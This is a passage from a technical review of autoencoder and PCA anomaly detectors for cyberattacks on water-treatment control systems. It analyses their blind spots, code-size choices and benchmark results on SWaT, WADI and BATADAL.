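| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | the sensors disagree by a fifth of their range |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 | both report five times the highest level in training |
| (5, 4.8) | (4.9, 4.9) | 0.01 | both extreme, with the same disagreement as in row two |

The error measures whether the two sensors agree, not whether the level is safe or even possible. This works well against an attacker who freezes one sensor, because the two readings soon differ. It fails if the attacker shifts both readings by the same amount. It also fails if the attacker overfills the tank while both sensors read correctly, unless some other signal in the record reveals the attack. Readings far outside the training range do occur in real data. The SWaT analyser AIT402, for example, reached 2.1 on this scale during the test period.

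The same algebra shows how much of a single-sensor attack a linear network can register. Start from a reading that the network rebuilds perfectly and change signal *i* by an amount $\delta$. The squared errors, summed over all the signals, then come to

$$\delta^2\Bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_{ij}^2\Bigr).$$

Each column of $V$ has length one, so the bracketed sums for all $n$ signals add up to $k$. Averaged over the signals, a share of $1-k/n$ of the squared change therefore remains as error. In the tank example, raising the first sensor of (0.4, 0.4) by 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.4). The squared change is 0.04, and half of it, 0.02, remains as total error, or 0.01 per signal. If the code is a tenth of the input size, the average share is nine tenths.

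This is a good argument for a small code, with two qualifications. First, a smaller code also increases the errors on normal readings, and an alarm depends on how the errors during an attack compare with those. Second, the share can vary greatly between signals. If a signal varies widely and is unrelated to the others, PCA gives it a direction almost to itself, and the network reproduces whatever value it receives, true or false. More training on the same record would help little, because the other signals contain no information about what that value should be.

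### Nonlinear networks

Bouman and Heskes first extend the argument to a network simple enough to solve by hand. The training points again lie along (1,1), and the code is a single ReLU unit whose bias keeps it on for all of them. A ReLU unit that is on acts as a linear function, and this one is still on at (5,5), so the reconstruction error there is again zero. Far enough in the opposite direction, the unit switches off and the error grows.

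Bouman and Heskes then trained small networks on three kinds of constructed two-dimensional data: one cloud of 100 points, two separate clouds, and a noisy banana-shaped curve. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. They mapped the reconstruction error across the plane and marked the areas where it fell below 0.1.

With ReLU units and a single cloud, one such area lay well outside the data, and errors there were lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. The banana-shaped data produced even larger such areas. With two clouds, the network also reconstructed points in the gap between them well. Bouman and Heskes explain the outer areas by the way ReLU units switch. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units turn on or off, so the network behaves linearly and the argument from PCA applies again. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof. If the encoder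 and decoder don't match exactly out there, the error rises again with distance.

Sigmoid units, which level off for very large and very small inputs, did better. With a single cloud, the low-error area ended about where the data did. With two clouds, a band of low error ran between them, with errors below those of many, though not all, normal points. Tanh levels off in the same way, so it may be the safer choice against extreme readings in Kravchik and Shabtai's design, which allows ReLU or tanh. It would not necessarily help in the gap between clouds. Plants have such gaps wherever equipment switches between two states, and a reading halfway between "pump off" and "pump at full speed" may signal trouble.

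Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on real images, the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST collection. Its code had only two numbers. They picked points in the space of codes, decoded each into an artificial image, and passed that image through the network. One image from outside the region of the training codes resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014. The lowest error for any normal image was 8.47, about 600 times as large. A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61.

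These images prove that blind spots exist, but not that they are common. Bouman and Heskes searched for blind spots and report that they did not find them in every case. Whether they appeared depended on which digits counted as normal and on the random starting weights, and sometimes a low-error region disappeared after one training epoch and returned after the next. One low-error region with few training points contained diagonally written 1s, which a user would want the network to accept.

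The two-number code was also too small for these digits, which raises the errors on normal images and makes the contrast look starker. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network for 4, 5 and 7 and measured its AUC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a larger error than a random normal example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The original network scored 0.866, and a version with a nine-number code scored 0.893.

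Bouman and Heskes did not test plant data, and their experiments do not show how often a real attack would fall in a low-error region. But their practical advice is fairly easy to apply to plants. They recommend searching a trained network for such regions before relying on it, using an optimisation method if the code is too large to scan on a grid. The search needs no attack examples. An engineer could decode unusual codes into artificial plant readings, keep those with small errors, and ask an operator whether any would be dangerous.

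### Choosing a small enough code

A year before Bouman and Heskes, Cai and colleagues tried to give the method a firmer theoretical basis. They addressed the "identical shortcut", a theory that autoencoders miss anomalies because they learn to copy every input. Let *D* be the width of the layer just before the code and *d* the size of the code. Copying every input would require the two weight matrices around the code to multiply to the identity matrix. That sets *D*² equations for 2*Dd* unknown weights, and Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if *d* is less than half of *D*.

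The conclusion is right and can be made stronger. The product of the two matrices has rank at most *d*, so it cannot be the identity for any *d* below *D*. But a network that cannot copy every input can still copy some abnormal ones. With three linked sensors and a code of one number, *d* is below half of *D*, and (5, 5, 5) still has an error of zero. The MNIST tests used a code of two numbers, which is far below the limit, and Bouman and Heskes take this as proof that the shortcut did not cause the failures they found.

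Cai and colleagues were aware that avoiding the shortcut is not enough, and a second argument of theirs uses information theory. Ideally, the code should carry all the information in the normal data and nothing more, so that it has no room to describe an anomaly. They recommend shrinking the code until its information content matches that of normal data. They tested this on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans, with these AUCs:

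| Code size | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** |
| 4 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Code size matters, but the best size for X-rays works poorly on the Brain Tumor scans, where a code of one number does worse than guessing. Cai and colleagues found the best sizes from the test results, which required labelled anomalies, and they call this undesirable. The benchmark study *MedIAnomaly* (2024) also calls code size the most effective control, and it describes choosing the right size as an unresolved problem. A plant with only normal records has no labelled anomalies, so it cannot choose the size from test results as Cai and colleagues did.

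Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), an ordinary autoencoder for particle collisions generally detected anomalies less well as its code grew from 4 to 12 numbers, and its results varied more between training runs. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) tests widths from 5 to 300 on numerical tables and finds that extra units beyond a certain point neither help nor hurt. However, that network has a special design in which a clipping margin keeps the error on outliers high.

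### Checking the position as well as the error

Engineers who monitor industrial processes with PCA have long had a remedy for the (5,5) problem. They calculate two statistics for each reading:

$$Q=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2,\qquad T^2=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

*Q* is the squared reconstruction error summed over the signals. Hotelling's *T*² measures how far the reading lies from the mean within the subspace, where $z_j$ is the reading's coordinate along the *j*-th principal direction, measured from the mean, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data in that direction. A monitor raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds its limit.

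If the readings from the two tank sensors had been spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, $\lambda$ would be 1/6, and the statistics would be as follows.

| Reading | *Q* | *T*² |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the highest level in training | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 243 |

The pair catches both abnormal readings, which neither statistic would do alone. It can still miss abnormal readings that fall between clusters of normal ones. Suppose the sensors are two flow meters on one pipe, and the pump is off half the time and at full speed the other half. The training points cluster near (0,0) and (1,1), and their mean is (0.5, 0.5). If a half-blocked pipe produces exactly this mean reading, *Q* and *T*² are both 0.

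An autoencoder can use the same remedy, with the distance measured between codes. Bouman and Heskes mention a 2018 proposal by Taylor Denouden and others that adds such a distance to the reconstruction error. They doubt that distances or densities in the code space are always reliable, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. This objection is weaker when a detector checks both the distance and the reconstruction error. If an abnormal reading has nearly the same code as a normal one, the decoder will usually produce nearly the same output for both. The abnormal reading can then have a small error only if it lies close to that output, and so close to a normal reading. The gap problem remains, because a simple distance from the centre counts an empty region as normal. Distinguishing that region from normal data would require a model of the density of the codes.

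A range limit on each sensor is simpler still. After the usual scaling, any value below 0 or above 1 is outside the training range, so the check takes almost no computation and catches (5, 5) at once. It misses the half-blocked pipe and (0.6, 0.4), though the autoencoder helps with the second. A limit set at the edge of a short training record will also raise false alarms when a signal legitimately goes a little further. Still, there is little reason to run an autoencoder without range limits, since they take so little computation and fix the method's most embarrassing failure.

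Other proposals change the training so that reconstruction error grows outside the training data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states the goal that a reading's error should be larger where the training data are sparser. Battikh and Lenskiy train part of the network a second time to reconstruct negative examples badly, using examples from a domain similar to that of the normal data. A plant would have to find or invent such examples. Yamaç and colleagues need only normal data. They perturb it and train the network to keep the reconstruction close to the original and far from the perturbed copy. On the MNIST digits, this alone raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.897, and a fuller version with a second autoencoder inside the first reached 0.929. The guarantee they prove covers only the neighbourhood of the perturbations they sampled, so a plant's engineers would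 have to anticipate the right kinds of disturbance.

### Whether the bottleneck is needed at all

If a linear autoencoder's code is as large as its input and the training data vary in every direction, the network can minimize reconstruction error only by copying the input. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) challenges the belief that the same is true of nonlinear networks.

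They removed the bottleneck in two ways, by making the code at least as large as the input and by adding skip connections, which carry information around the code from encoder layers to decoder layers. They tested plain autoencoders, variational ones, and Bayesian ones, which average over many versions of the weights. The data were two pairs of image collections, eight tables from a standard collection of outlier problems, and two industrial sensor sets, ZeMA and STRATH. ZeMA comes from a hydraulic test rig with worn components, and STRATH from a forging process that sometimes produced defective parts. The table gives the plain autoencoder's mean AUCs, and its last row gives the average over the different network types.

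| Data | Small code | Small code, skips | Large code | Large code, skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR vs SVHN (images) | 0.686 | 0.816 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST (images) | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Eight tables | 0.819 | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| ZeMA | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| STRATH | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| All data, all network types | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.867 |

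The networks without a bottleneck did not learn to copy everything, or their scores would be near 0.5. It is less clear that they are better than networks with one. Enlarging the code added only 0.010 on average, about one standard error, and nearly all of the gain came from skip connections. On FashionMNIST, skip connections made the plain autoencoder considerably worse. The headline comparison is on CIFAR and SVHN, where the best network without a bottleneck scored 0.857 according to the abstract (0.849 in the results table) and the best one with a bottleneck scored 0.696. No other data set shows a gap nearly as large.

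The two industrial data sets are the closest to plant data in this debate, but they don't test attack detection. Every ZeMA task and three of the four STRATH tasks used a single sensor, so detection mostly depended on the shape of one signal over time. It depended little on the relations between sensors, which are the main reason to use an autoencoder on a plant. The anomalies were wear and defects, which nobody was trying to hide.

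Yong and Brintrup suggest that nonlinear functions, the training algorithm and a mild penalty on large weights keep a wide network from copying its input. They point to earlier findings that overly large autoencoders tend to return the nearest training example instead of the input, which would be ideal behaviour for a detector. They have no proof that a wide network never learns to copy, and they acknowledge that it might do so easily on some data.

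Later work supports the narrower part of their case. Cai and colleagues also saw no exact copying on the RSNA X-rays when the code was larger than half the layer before it, and abnormal images still had larger errors than normal ones. But detection was much better with small codes. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, provide the strongest evidence against removing every limit. They built a large network with skip connections at all levels and tested it on seven sets of medical images. With clean training images and no restriction on the flow of information, the network's mean AUC was 0.590, a failure they describe as a collapse into copying. The mean AUC rose to 0.805 when they added noise to everything the encoder passed to the decoder.

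That network's code has 32,768 elements for images of 128 by 128 pixels, so it is not small in the usual sense. The noise makes it a bottleneck by limiting how much information each element can carry. The mean AUC rose further, to 0.828, when Hanaoka and colleagues also corrupted the input images and trained the network to restore the clean ones. A network of this kind seems to need some restriction when its inputs are not corrupted, but a short code is only one way to impose it.

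Kravchik and Shabtai's detector has an optional noise layer, a form of input corruption, which may help explain why the detector can work even if its code is larger than its input. Checking the code size matters most when an engineer leaves that layer out.

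## What the method's proponents measured

Between 2017 and 2022, the engineers who proposed autoencoders for control systems tested them on the recorded attacks in BATADAL, SWaT and WADI. They wanted to find out how often a real attack produces readings that an autoencoder reconstructs well, which cannot be determined from theory. Their scores are the method's founding results, and researchers have since turned to newer detectors. *PIA* (2026) uses a plain autoencoder and PCA only as baselines for a newer detector. *Dual-Branch Graph Learning with Frequency Gating for Industrial Sensor Anomaly and Cyberattack* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.966 on SWaT and 0.905 on WADI for a graph-based network, well above the early autoencoders. But papers use different rules to count flagged time, so a higher F1 in a later paper does not always mean better detection.

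### Forerunners and the first tests on BATADAL

The idea was applied to faulty sensors before it was applied to attacks. In the early 1990s the chemical engineer Mark Kramer used networks with a narrow inner layer, then called autoassociative networks, to filter noise from process measurements and to find and replace the readings of failed sensors. In 2014 Mayu Sakurada and Takehisa Yairi compared autoencoders with PCA on a simulated chaotic system and on spacecraft telemetry, and found that the autoencoders detected subtle anomalies that PCA missed.

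Riccardo Taormina and Stefano Galelli, who helped organise the BATADAL competition, applied the method to attacks on water networks. They described a first version in *Real-Time Detection of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Water Distribution Systems Using Deep Learning* (2017) and a fuller one in *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018). Their model is an autoencoder with several layers, trained only on data from normal operation. The notes to their published code, *AutoEncoders for Event Detection (AEED)*, describe the method as detecting inconsistencies in the physical relationships between readings.

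Taormina and Galelli report that their detector found all 14 attacks in the BATADAL files, including those in which the attackers falsified the data sent to the supervisory system. They also used the residuals to locate the attacked components, though this partly required expert judgement. Kravchik and Shabtai, who developed their own detector in parallel, report an F1 score of 0.886 for Taormina and Galelli's detector.

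### How the competition scored detectors

BATADAL results usually come with a second figure, the competition score *S*. It gives equal weight to speed and to correct classification:

$$S=\tfrac12 S_{\text{TTD}}+\tfrac12 S_{\text{CLF}},\qquad S_{\text{TTD}}=1-\frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{\text{TTD}_i}{\Delta t_i},\qquad S_{\text{CLF}}=\frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$$

$\text{TTD}_i$ is the time the detector takes to detect attack *i*, and $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that attack. If the detector misses the attack, $\text{TTD}_i$ equals $\Delta t_i$. TPR is the recall, and TNR is the share of normal hours that the detector does not flag. If a detector takes 5 hours to detect a 50-hour attack and detects the other six attacks immediately, its $S_{\text{TTD}}$ is 1 − 0.1/7, or about 0.986.

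The score penalises false alarms only lightly. Taormina and colleagues note that a constant alarm would score 0.75 and no alarm at all would score 0.25. They chose this bias because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The team with 541 hours of false alarms had flagged almost a third of all normal hours, which lowered its final score by only 0.08. The last-placed team scored 0.534, less than a constant alarm would have scored.

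Because $\text{TTD}_i$ is divided by the length of the attack, detecting a 2-hour attack after one hour counts the same as detecting a 10-hour attack after five. An operator may care more about how much water has overflowed before detection. F1 is therefore more useful than *S* for comparing false alarms, and *S* adds some information about speed.

### Results on the three data sets

Kravchik and Shabtai tested several detectors on all three data sets, using largely the same alarm rule. Besides the undercomplete autoencoder, they tried PCA on single readings and on short windows of readings, a variational autoencoder, and a convolutional network. The convolutional network slides small filters along the time axis, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. In their 2018 work, a network of this type detected 31 of the 36 SWaT attacks.

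The table gives the best F1 for each detector, with precision and recall in brackets. For BATADAL, precision and recall are calculated from the published F1 and $S_{\text{CLF}}$.

| Detector | BATADAL | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercomplete autoencoder | 0.919 (0.99, 0.86) | 0.844 (0.89, 0.80) | 0.750 (0.83, 0.68) |
| PCA, single readings | 0.875 (0.96, 0.80) | 0.817 (0.89, 0.76) | 0.653 (0.76, 0.57) |
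| PCA, windows | 0.826 | 0.879 (0.92, 0.84) | 0.683 (0.81, 0.59) |
| Convolutional network | 0.833 (0.92, 0.76) | 0.871 (0.97, 0.79) | 0.714 (0.70, 0.73) |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.783 (0.86, 0.72) | – | – |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.937 (0.94, 0.93) | 0.873 (0.92, 0.83) | not applicable |

On BATADAL, the autoencoder detected all seven attacks. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 348 of the 407 attack hours and raised false alarms for two or three hours. Its $S_{\text{TTD}}$ was 0.925, equivalent to detecting a 60-hour attack after four and a half hours.

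The autoencoder's overall score of 0.926 would have put it fourth in the competition, behind a team that used PCA and scored 0.927. Kravchik and Shabtai's comparison table omits both that team and the winner, whose simulation-based method they considered inapplicable to real plants.

On SWaT, the autoencoder did worse than both windowed PCA and the convolutional network. On WADI it did better than the other methods, though it still missed about a third of the attack time. Kravchik and Shabtai asked WADI's creators why all the scores were lower on that dataset, and learned that some sensors were faulty or very noisy and that consumer demand was irregular. They conclude that WADI is probably the most realistic of the three tests. If so, 0.750 is a better guide than 0.919 to how the method might perform in a plant, though it still comes from a laboratory.

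Careful data preparation seems to matter more than the choice of network. Another group had earlier reported an F1 of 0.10 for PCA on WADI, while Kravchik and Shabtai got 0.653 from a form of PCA that needs no neural network. They attribute much of the difference to removing twelve unstable signals. The F1 scores of the detectors in their own WADI comparison differ by much less.

### Best runs and averages

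The autoencoder's 0.919 on BATADAL is the result of its best run. For networks with one layer and a code ratio of 0.5, Kravchik and Shabtai also give average F1 scores:

| Readings per sequence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, BATADAL | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| Variational autoencoder, BATADAL | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.773 |
| Autoencoder, WADI | 0.691 | 0.618 | 0.691 | 0.732 |

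The best run scores higher than the average because neural networks start from random weights, so two runs with identical settings can end up with different errors. Differences in settings add to the spread. If, hypothetically, a network's F1 varied around 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 20 runs would score about 0.917 on average, even though all 20 used the same method.

An operator who trains the detector once should expect a result near the average. Picking out the best run in advance would require labelled attacks, which the operator does not have.

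PCA always gives the same result for the same data and settings, so the fairer comparison on BATADAL is between its 0.875 and the autoencoder's averages of 0.864 to 0.889, which shows practically no difference. On WADI, the autoencoder's averages range from 0.618 to 0.732, while windowed PCA reached 0.683. The autoencoder's lead in the main table comes at least partly from comparing its best runs with PCA's single result.

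### Why the variational autoencoder did worse

An ordinary autoencoder assigns each input one code. A variational autoencoder assigns it a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the code, and draws the code at random:

$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1)$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes departs from a standard normal. The penalty helps the network generate new examples, which an attack detector does not need to do, by making random draws from the standard normal decode into something plausible.

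Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the less precise reconstructions and lower recall to this generative design, and compare the result with similar findings for images. The likely mechanism is that neighbouring plant states get overlapping codes. A code then doesn't identify a single state, so the decoder outputs a blend of the possible ones. This increases the errors on normal readings, so the threshold must be higher, and weak attacks no longer exceed it.

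On BATADAL the plain autoencoder's average lead over the variational one was large, between 0.10 and 0.17 depending on sequence length. Results on the other data sets favor it less strongly. Fährmann, Damer and colleagues (2022), in *Lightweight Long Short-Term Memory Variational Auto-Encoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, credit Kravchik and Shabtai with slightly different scores, apparently from the 2022 journal version of Kravchik and Shabtai's paper. In these, the plain autoencoder scores 0.861 on SWaT and 0.754 on WADI, compared with 0.855 and 0.718 for the variational one. The plain autoencoder still leads, but the difference on SWaT is too small to mean much. Its main advantage may be that less can go wrong, since there is no penalty to balance against the reconstruction error.

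### Why PCA came so close

Kravchik and Shabtai included PCA as a baseline. They kept half as many principal directions as there were signals, rebuilt the readings from them, and calculated residuals for each signal just as they did for the autoencoder. They write that PCA's performance surprised them, and explain it by saying that many of the relations between signals in SWaT are linear.

The physics of a tank makes this plausible. If *h* is the water level, *A* the area of the tank, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ the flows, then over a short interval $\Delta t$

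$$h_{t+1}-h_t=\frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}\right).$$

The equation is linear in the levels and flows, but it contains the level at two different moments, so PCA needs a window of readings to represent it. On SWaT, lengthening the window from one reading to seven raised the F1 from 0.817 to 0.879. Control rules, such as starting a pump below one level and stopping it above another, are not linear. An autoencoder should have an advantage over PCA on such rules, but these scores suggest that most of the staged attacks also disturbed some linear relation.

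Windows had the opposite effect on BATADAL, where the F1 fell from 0.875 for single readings to 0.479 for windows of ten. Kravchik and Shabtai do not explain the fall, but the sizes of their PCA models suggest a reason. The stored model grows roughly in proportion to the window, from 6 kilobytes for one reading to 81 for 18 readings. It would have grown with the square of the window's length if the number of principal directions had grown too, so that number probably stayed fixed and longer windows were compressed much more. SWaT loses little from this because its readings are 5 seconds apart and nearly repeat one another. BATADAL's hourly readings differ much more from one to the next, so a code of the same size loses more as the window grows.

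It is unclear how much windows help on WADI. In one of Kravchik and Shabtai's tables, the score rises from 0.54 for single readings to 0.683 for a window of eight, a gain of 0.14. In another, it rises from 0.653 for single readings to 0.683 for a window of four, a gain of only 0.03.

Kravchik and Shabtai recommend trying PCA before neural networks. If a plant can run several detectors, they suggest combining an autoencoder with a convolutional network. If it can run only one neural network, they favour the autoencoder, which they expect to need little adjustment in most cases, whereas the convolutional network needs tuning to remove false alarms. The advice to begin with PCA is sound, because an engineer who skips it can't tell whether the network adds anything. Their own results support this advice more strongly than their headline scores do.

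### Training time and model size

All of these detectors are cheap to train and store. Kravchik and Shabtai measured the following on BATADAL:

| Model | Readings per sequence | Time per epoch | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 0.06 s | 6 KB |
| PCA | 18 | 0.44 s | 81 KB |
| Autoencoder | 1 | 0.27 s | 67 KB |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.31 s | 1,624 KB |
| Autoencoder | 18 | 0.46 s | 20,957 KB |
| Convolutional network, 8 layers | 18 | 0.88 s | 3,689 KB |

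PCA finds its solution in a single calculation, so its time in the table covers the whole training. An autoencoder needs many epochs, but 100 of them would take only about half a minute for sequences of five readings. SWaT has about eleven times as many training rows after thinning, so training would still take minutes. By contrast, Fährmann and colleagues cite an early recurrent detector for SWaT that took about two weeks to train on eight data-centre graphics processors and reached an F1 of 0.803.

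Besides saving money, the low cost of training a small network lets an engineer retrain it whenever the plant changes, or train twenty copies and see how much their alarms differ. Network size matters only on embedded devices, where the autoencoder is the better choice for short sequences and the convolutional network for long ones.

### Detection by frequency

Some attacks produce normal values with abnormal timing. For example, an attacker might make a pump that normally runs twice a day alternate between one hour on and one hour off. Each recorded state is still normal, but the pump now completes twelve cycles a day. In one BATADAL attack, the attackers changed a tank's thresholds so that two pumps kept switching on and off.

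Kravchik and Shabtai therefore trained a version of the autoencoder on frequencies instead of readings. For a window of *N* readings $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ from one signal, the discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency *k*, and the energy of a frequency band *B* is the sum over the frequencies within it:

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n e^{-2\pi i kn/N},\qquad E_B=\sum_{k\in B}|F_k|^2$$

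The method's proponents first find the dominant period of each signal, which is 24 hours in BATADAL. They then cut the record into overlapping windows of one to two periods, divide the spectrum of each window into ten bands, and keep the two or three bands with the most energy. These energies replace the readings as the autoencoder's input. Because each signal keeps its own bands, an engineer can still see which signal has the large reconstruction error.

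The F1 score rose from 0.919 to 0.937 on BATADAL and from 0.844 to 0.873 on SWaT. On BATADAL, recall rose from about 0.86 to 0.93, while precision fell from 0.99 to 0.94. The competition score there reached 0.969, against 0.970 for the winner, who had used the water network's hydraulic model. On SWaT, the frequency version still did slightly worse than windowed PCA, a much simpler method.

The method is sensitive to window length. In a selection of BATADAL results, windows of 24 and 36 hours gave F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.90, a window of 64 hours gave 0.765, and one of 128 hours gave 0.631. A long window also merges attacks that follow one another closely. SWaT has many short attacks in succession, and the detector usually reported them as one long attack, which lowered its precision.

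Frequency analysis does not work on WADI. Only 44 of the signals had a clear dominant frequency, with a period of 24 hours. The rest had no clear rhythm because the plant follows consumer demand, which changes from hour to hour. The window would have to cover at least a day, but WADI's attacks last about ten minutes, less than 1% of the window. With 15 or 16 attacks in a two-day test, almost every window would contain an attack. Frequency analysis is an option for plants with a steady production cycle and slow attacks, and an engineer can check for such a cycle before training a model.

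### Attempts to evade the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector may try to choose false readings that do not trigger it. Kravchik and Shabtai simulated an attacker who knows everything about the network, including its weights, but controls only the sensor values. The controller and the detector receive the same false values, so the attacker has to find values that mislead the controller without triggering the detector.

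The method's proponents took 18 SWaT attacks that used falsified sensors and searched for versions of each that would evade detection. The search calculates how the error changes with each reading, adjusts the readings to reduce it, and repeats until the error falls below the threshold. In one attack, the falsified level of a tank was far too high, so that the controller would drain the tank. The search succeeded against a convolutional network that modelled only this level. The false level stayed high, and the network predicted it closely. When they added one more signal to the model, the search could lower the error only by changing the level so much that the tank would no longer have drained. Autoencoders behaved in the same way. The search failed every time when the attacker could change each reading by at most 0.05 on the scaled range.

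This is encouraging, and it fits the idea that related signals constrain one another. But Kravchik and Shabtai used only recorded data, so they could not test how the plant would have responded to the altered readings. They also started from attacks that were not designed to evade a detector. The restriction on the attacker matters too, because in a 2019 study Alessandro Erba and colleagues, including Taormina and Galelli, let the attacker send the detector different data from what the controller received, and they evaded a detector based on autoencoders. Kravchik and Shabtai consider that attacker less realistic, although some of the BATADAL attacks already falsify data on the way to the supervisory system.

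### Later autoencoders

Later proponents mostly changed the network or added a second method to it. Fährmann and colleagues built a small variational autoencoder with LSTM layers, which process a sequence one reading at a time and retain information from earlier ones. The number of weights in these layers does not depend on sequence length. The larger of their two SWaT models has about 90,000 weights, takes up 352 kilobytes and trained in 38 minutes. Aslam, Tufail and colleagues (2024), in *An improved autoencoder-based approach for anomaly detection in industrial control systems*, aimed mainly to reduce false alarms. *Anomaly Detection and Objective Security Evaluation Using Autoencoder, Isolation Forest* (2025) combines an autoencoder with an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random and treats readings isolated after few splits as abnormal.

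| Detector | Data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fährmann and colleagues, threshold at mean plus one standard deviation | SWaT | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.845 |
| Fährmann and colleagues, threshold at 99th percentile | SWaT | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.778 |
| Aslam and colleagues | SWaT | 0.993 | 0.673 | 0.771 |
| Autoencoder with isolation forest | SWaT | 0.745 | 0.891 | 0.812 |
| Fährmann and colleagues, threshold at mean plus one standard deviation | WADI | 0.727 | 0.313 | 0.437 |
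| Autoencoder with isolation forest | WADI | 0.587 | 0.686 | 0.633 |

None of these detectors clearly improves on the F1 of 0.844 that Kravchik and Shabtai's plain autoencoder had reached on SWaT, but they balance false alarms and missed attacks very differently. Oliveira, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, count 54,621 attack readings among the 449,919 in the SWaT test record, or about 15 hours out of 125. At that ratio, the detector of Aslam and colleagues would raise about four minutes of false alarms and miss five hours of attack. The combination with an isolation forest, whose F1 differs by only 0.04, would raise more than four and a half hours of false alarms and miss well under two hours of attack.

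The two SWaT rows for Fährmann and colleagues come from the same kind of network with different thresholds. In their abstract, they highlight detecting 82.16% of the anomalies. That is the recall with the threshold at the 99th percentile, where about a quarter of the flagged time was a false alarm. Their best F1 comes from the other threshold.

Aslam and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.771, but the harmonic mean of their precision and recall is 0.80. Their accuracy of 96% sounds better than it is, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of the time on SWaT.

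### Staged attacks and chosen settings

All of SWaT's labelled attacks are in the test period, so anyone who adjusts a detector until its F1 is high has fitted it to the test data, even if the network never trained on an attack. Oliveira and colleagues did this openly with a convolutional forecasting network. To maximise F1, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far. Over 47 rounds, the average F1 of the leading candidates rose from 0.861 to 0.878, and the best reached 0.879.

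That gain of 0.017 came from tuning alone, and it is twice the lead of windowed PCA over the convolutional network in Kravchik and Shabtai's SWaT results. Rankings based on a difference of one or two hundredths may therefore be the result of one group tuning longer than another. Kravchik and Shabtai chose thresholds on normal validation data, but they compared many network designs by detection score and looked at the test period when deciding which signals to keep. Fährmann and colleagues criticise them for using different window lengths and threshold rules on different data sets, which they see as a sign of overfitting. Fährmann and colleagues used the same window and the same two threshold rules on both of their own data sets, and their recall on WADI was 0.31, less than half of Kravchik and Shabtai's. The networks also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

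The number of attacks is also small, so detecting all seven BATADAL attacks is not conclusive. A detector that catches only 65% of such attacks would still catch all seven about one time in twenty. The simulation also has oddities. Kravchik and Shabtai noticed that after one attack that should leave a tank overflowing, the plant returns to its regular cycle immediately, although it should need time to get rid of the excess water. They also found that the recorded state of a valve revealed the attack, even though the competition's description says the attackers replayed that signal.

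These experiments can show that a detector that needs little computation and is trained without any examples of attacks flags most of the attack time when researchers stage attacks on a small water plant and choose the settings themselves. SWaT and WADI come from the same university, whose researchers also helped create BATADAL. Taormina and colleagues warn that even on the same simulated network, a different set of attacks would probably have produced different results.

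## Independent re-evaluations under common rules

In 2022, Fung and colleagues trained autoencoders, convolutional networks and LSTM networks on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL using one procedure, to help engineers choose among published detectors that had each used different data preparation, alarm rules and scores. Performance did not depend closely on the architecture or its settings, and many published networks were larger than necessary. Four steps, which no earlier paper had taken together, made results better and easier to reproduce: correcting the attack labels, splitting the normal data at random, stopping the training early and dropping unstable signals.

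### Labels, splits and early stopping

Some of the attacks in SWaT failed, according to the data set's description, but their records are still labelled as attacks, and most researchers had counted them as such. A detector that raises no alarm during a failed attack is correct, but its score falls. If four of the 36 attacks had failed, a detector that found 27 of the other 32 would have a detection rate of 75% with the failed attacks included and 84% without them. Some of the labelled start and end times are also wrong. Fung and colleagues recommend removing the failed attacks and correcting the times.

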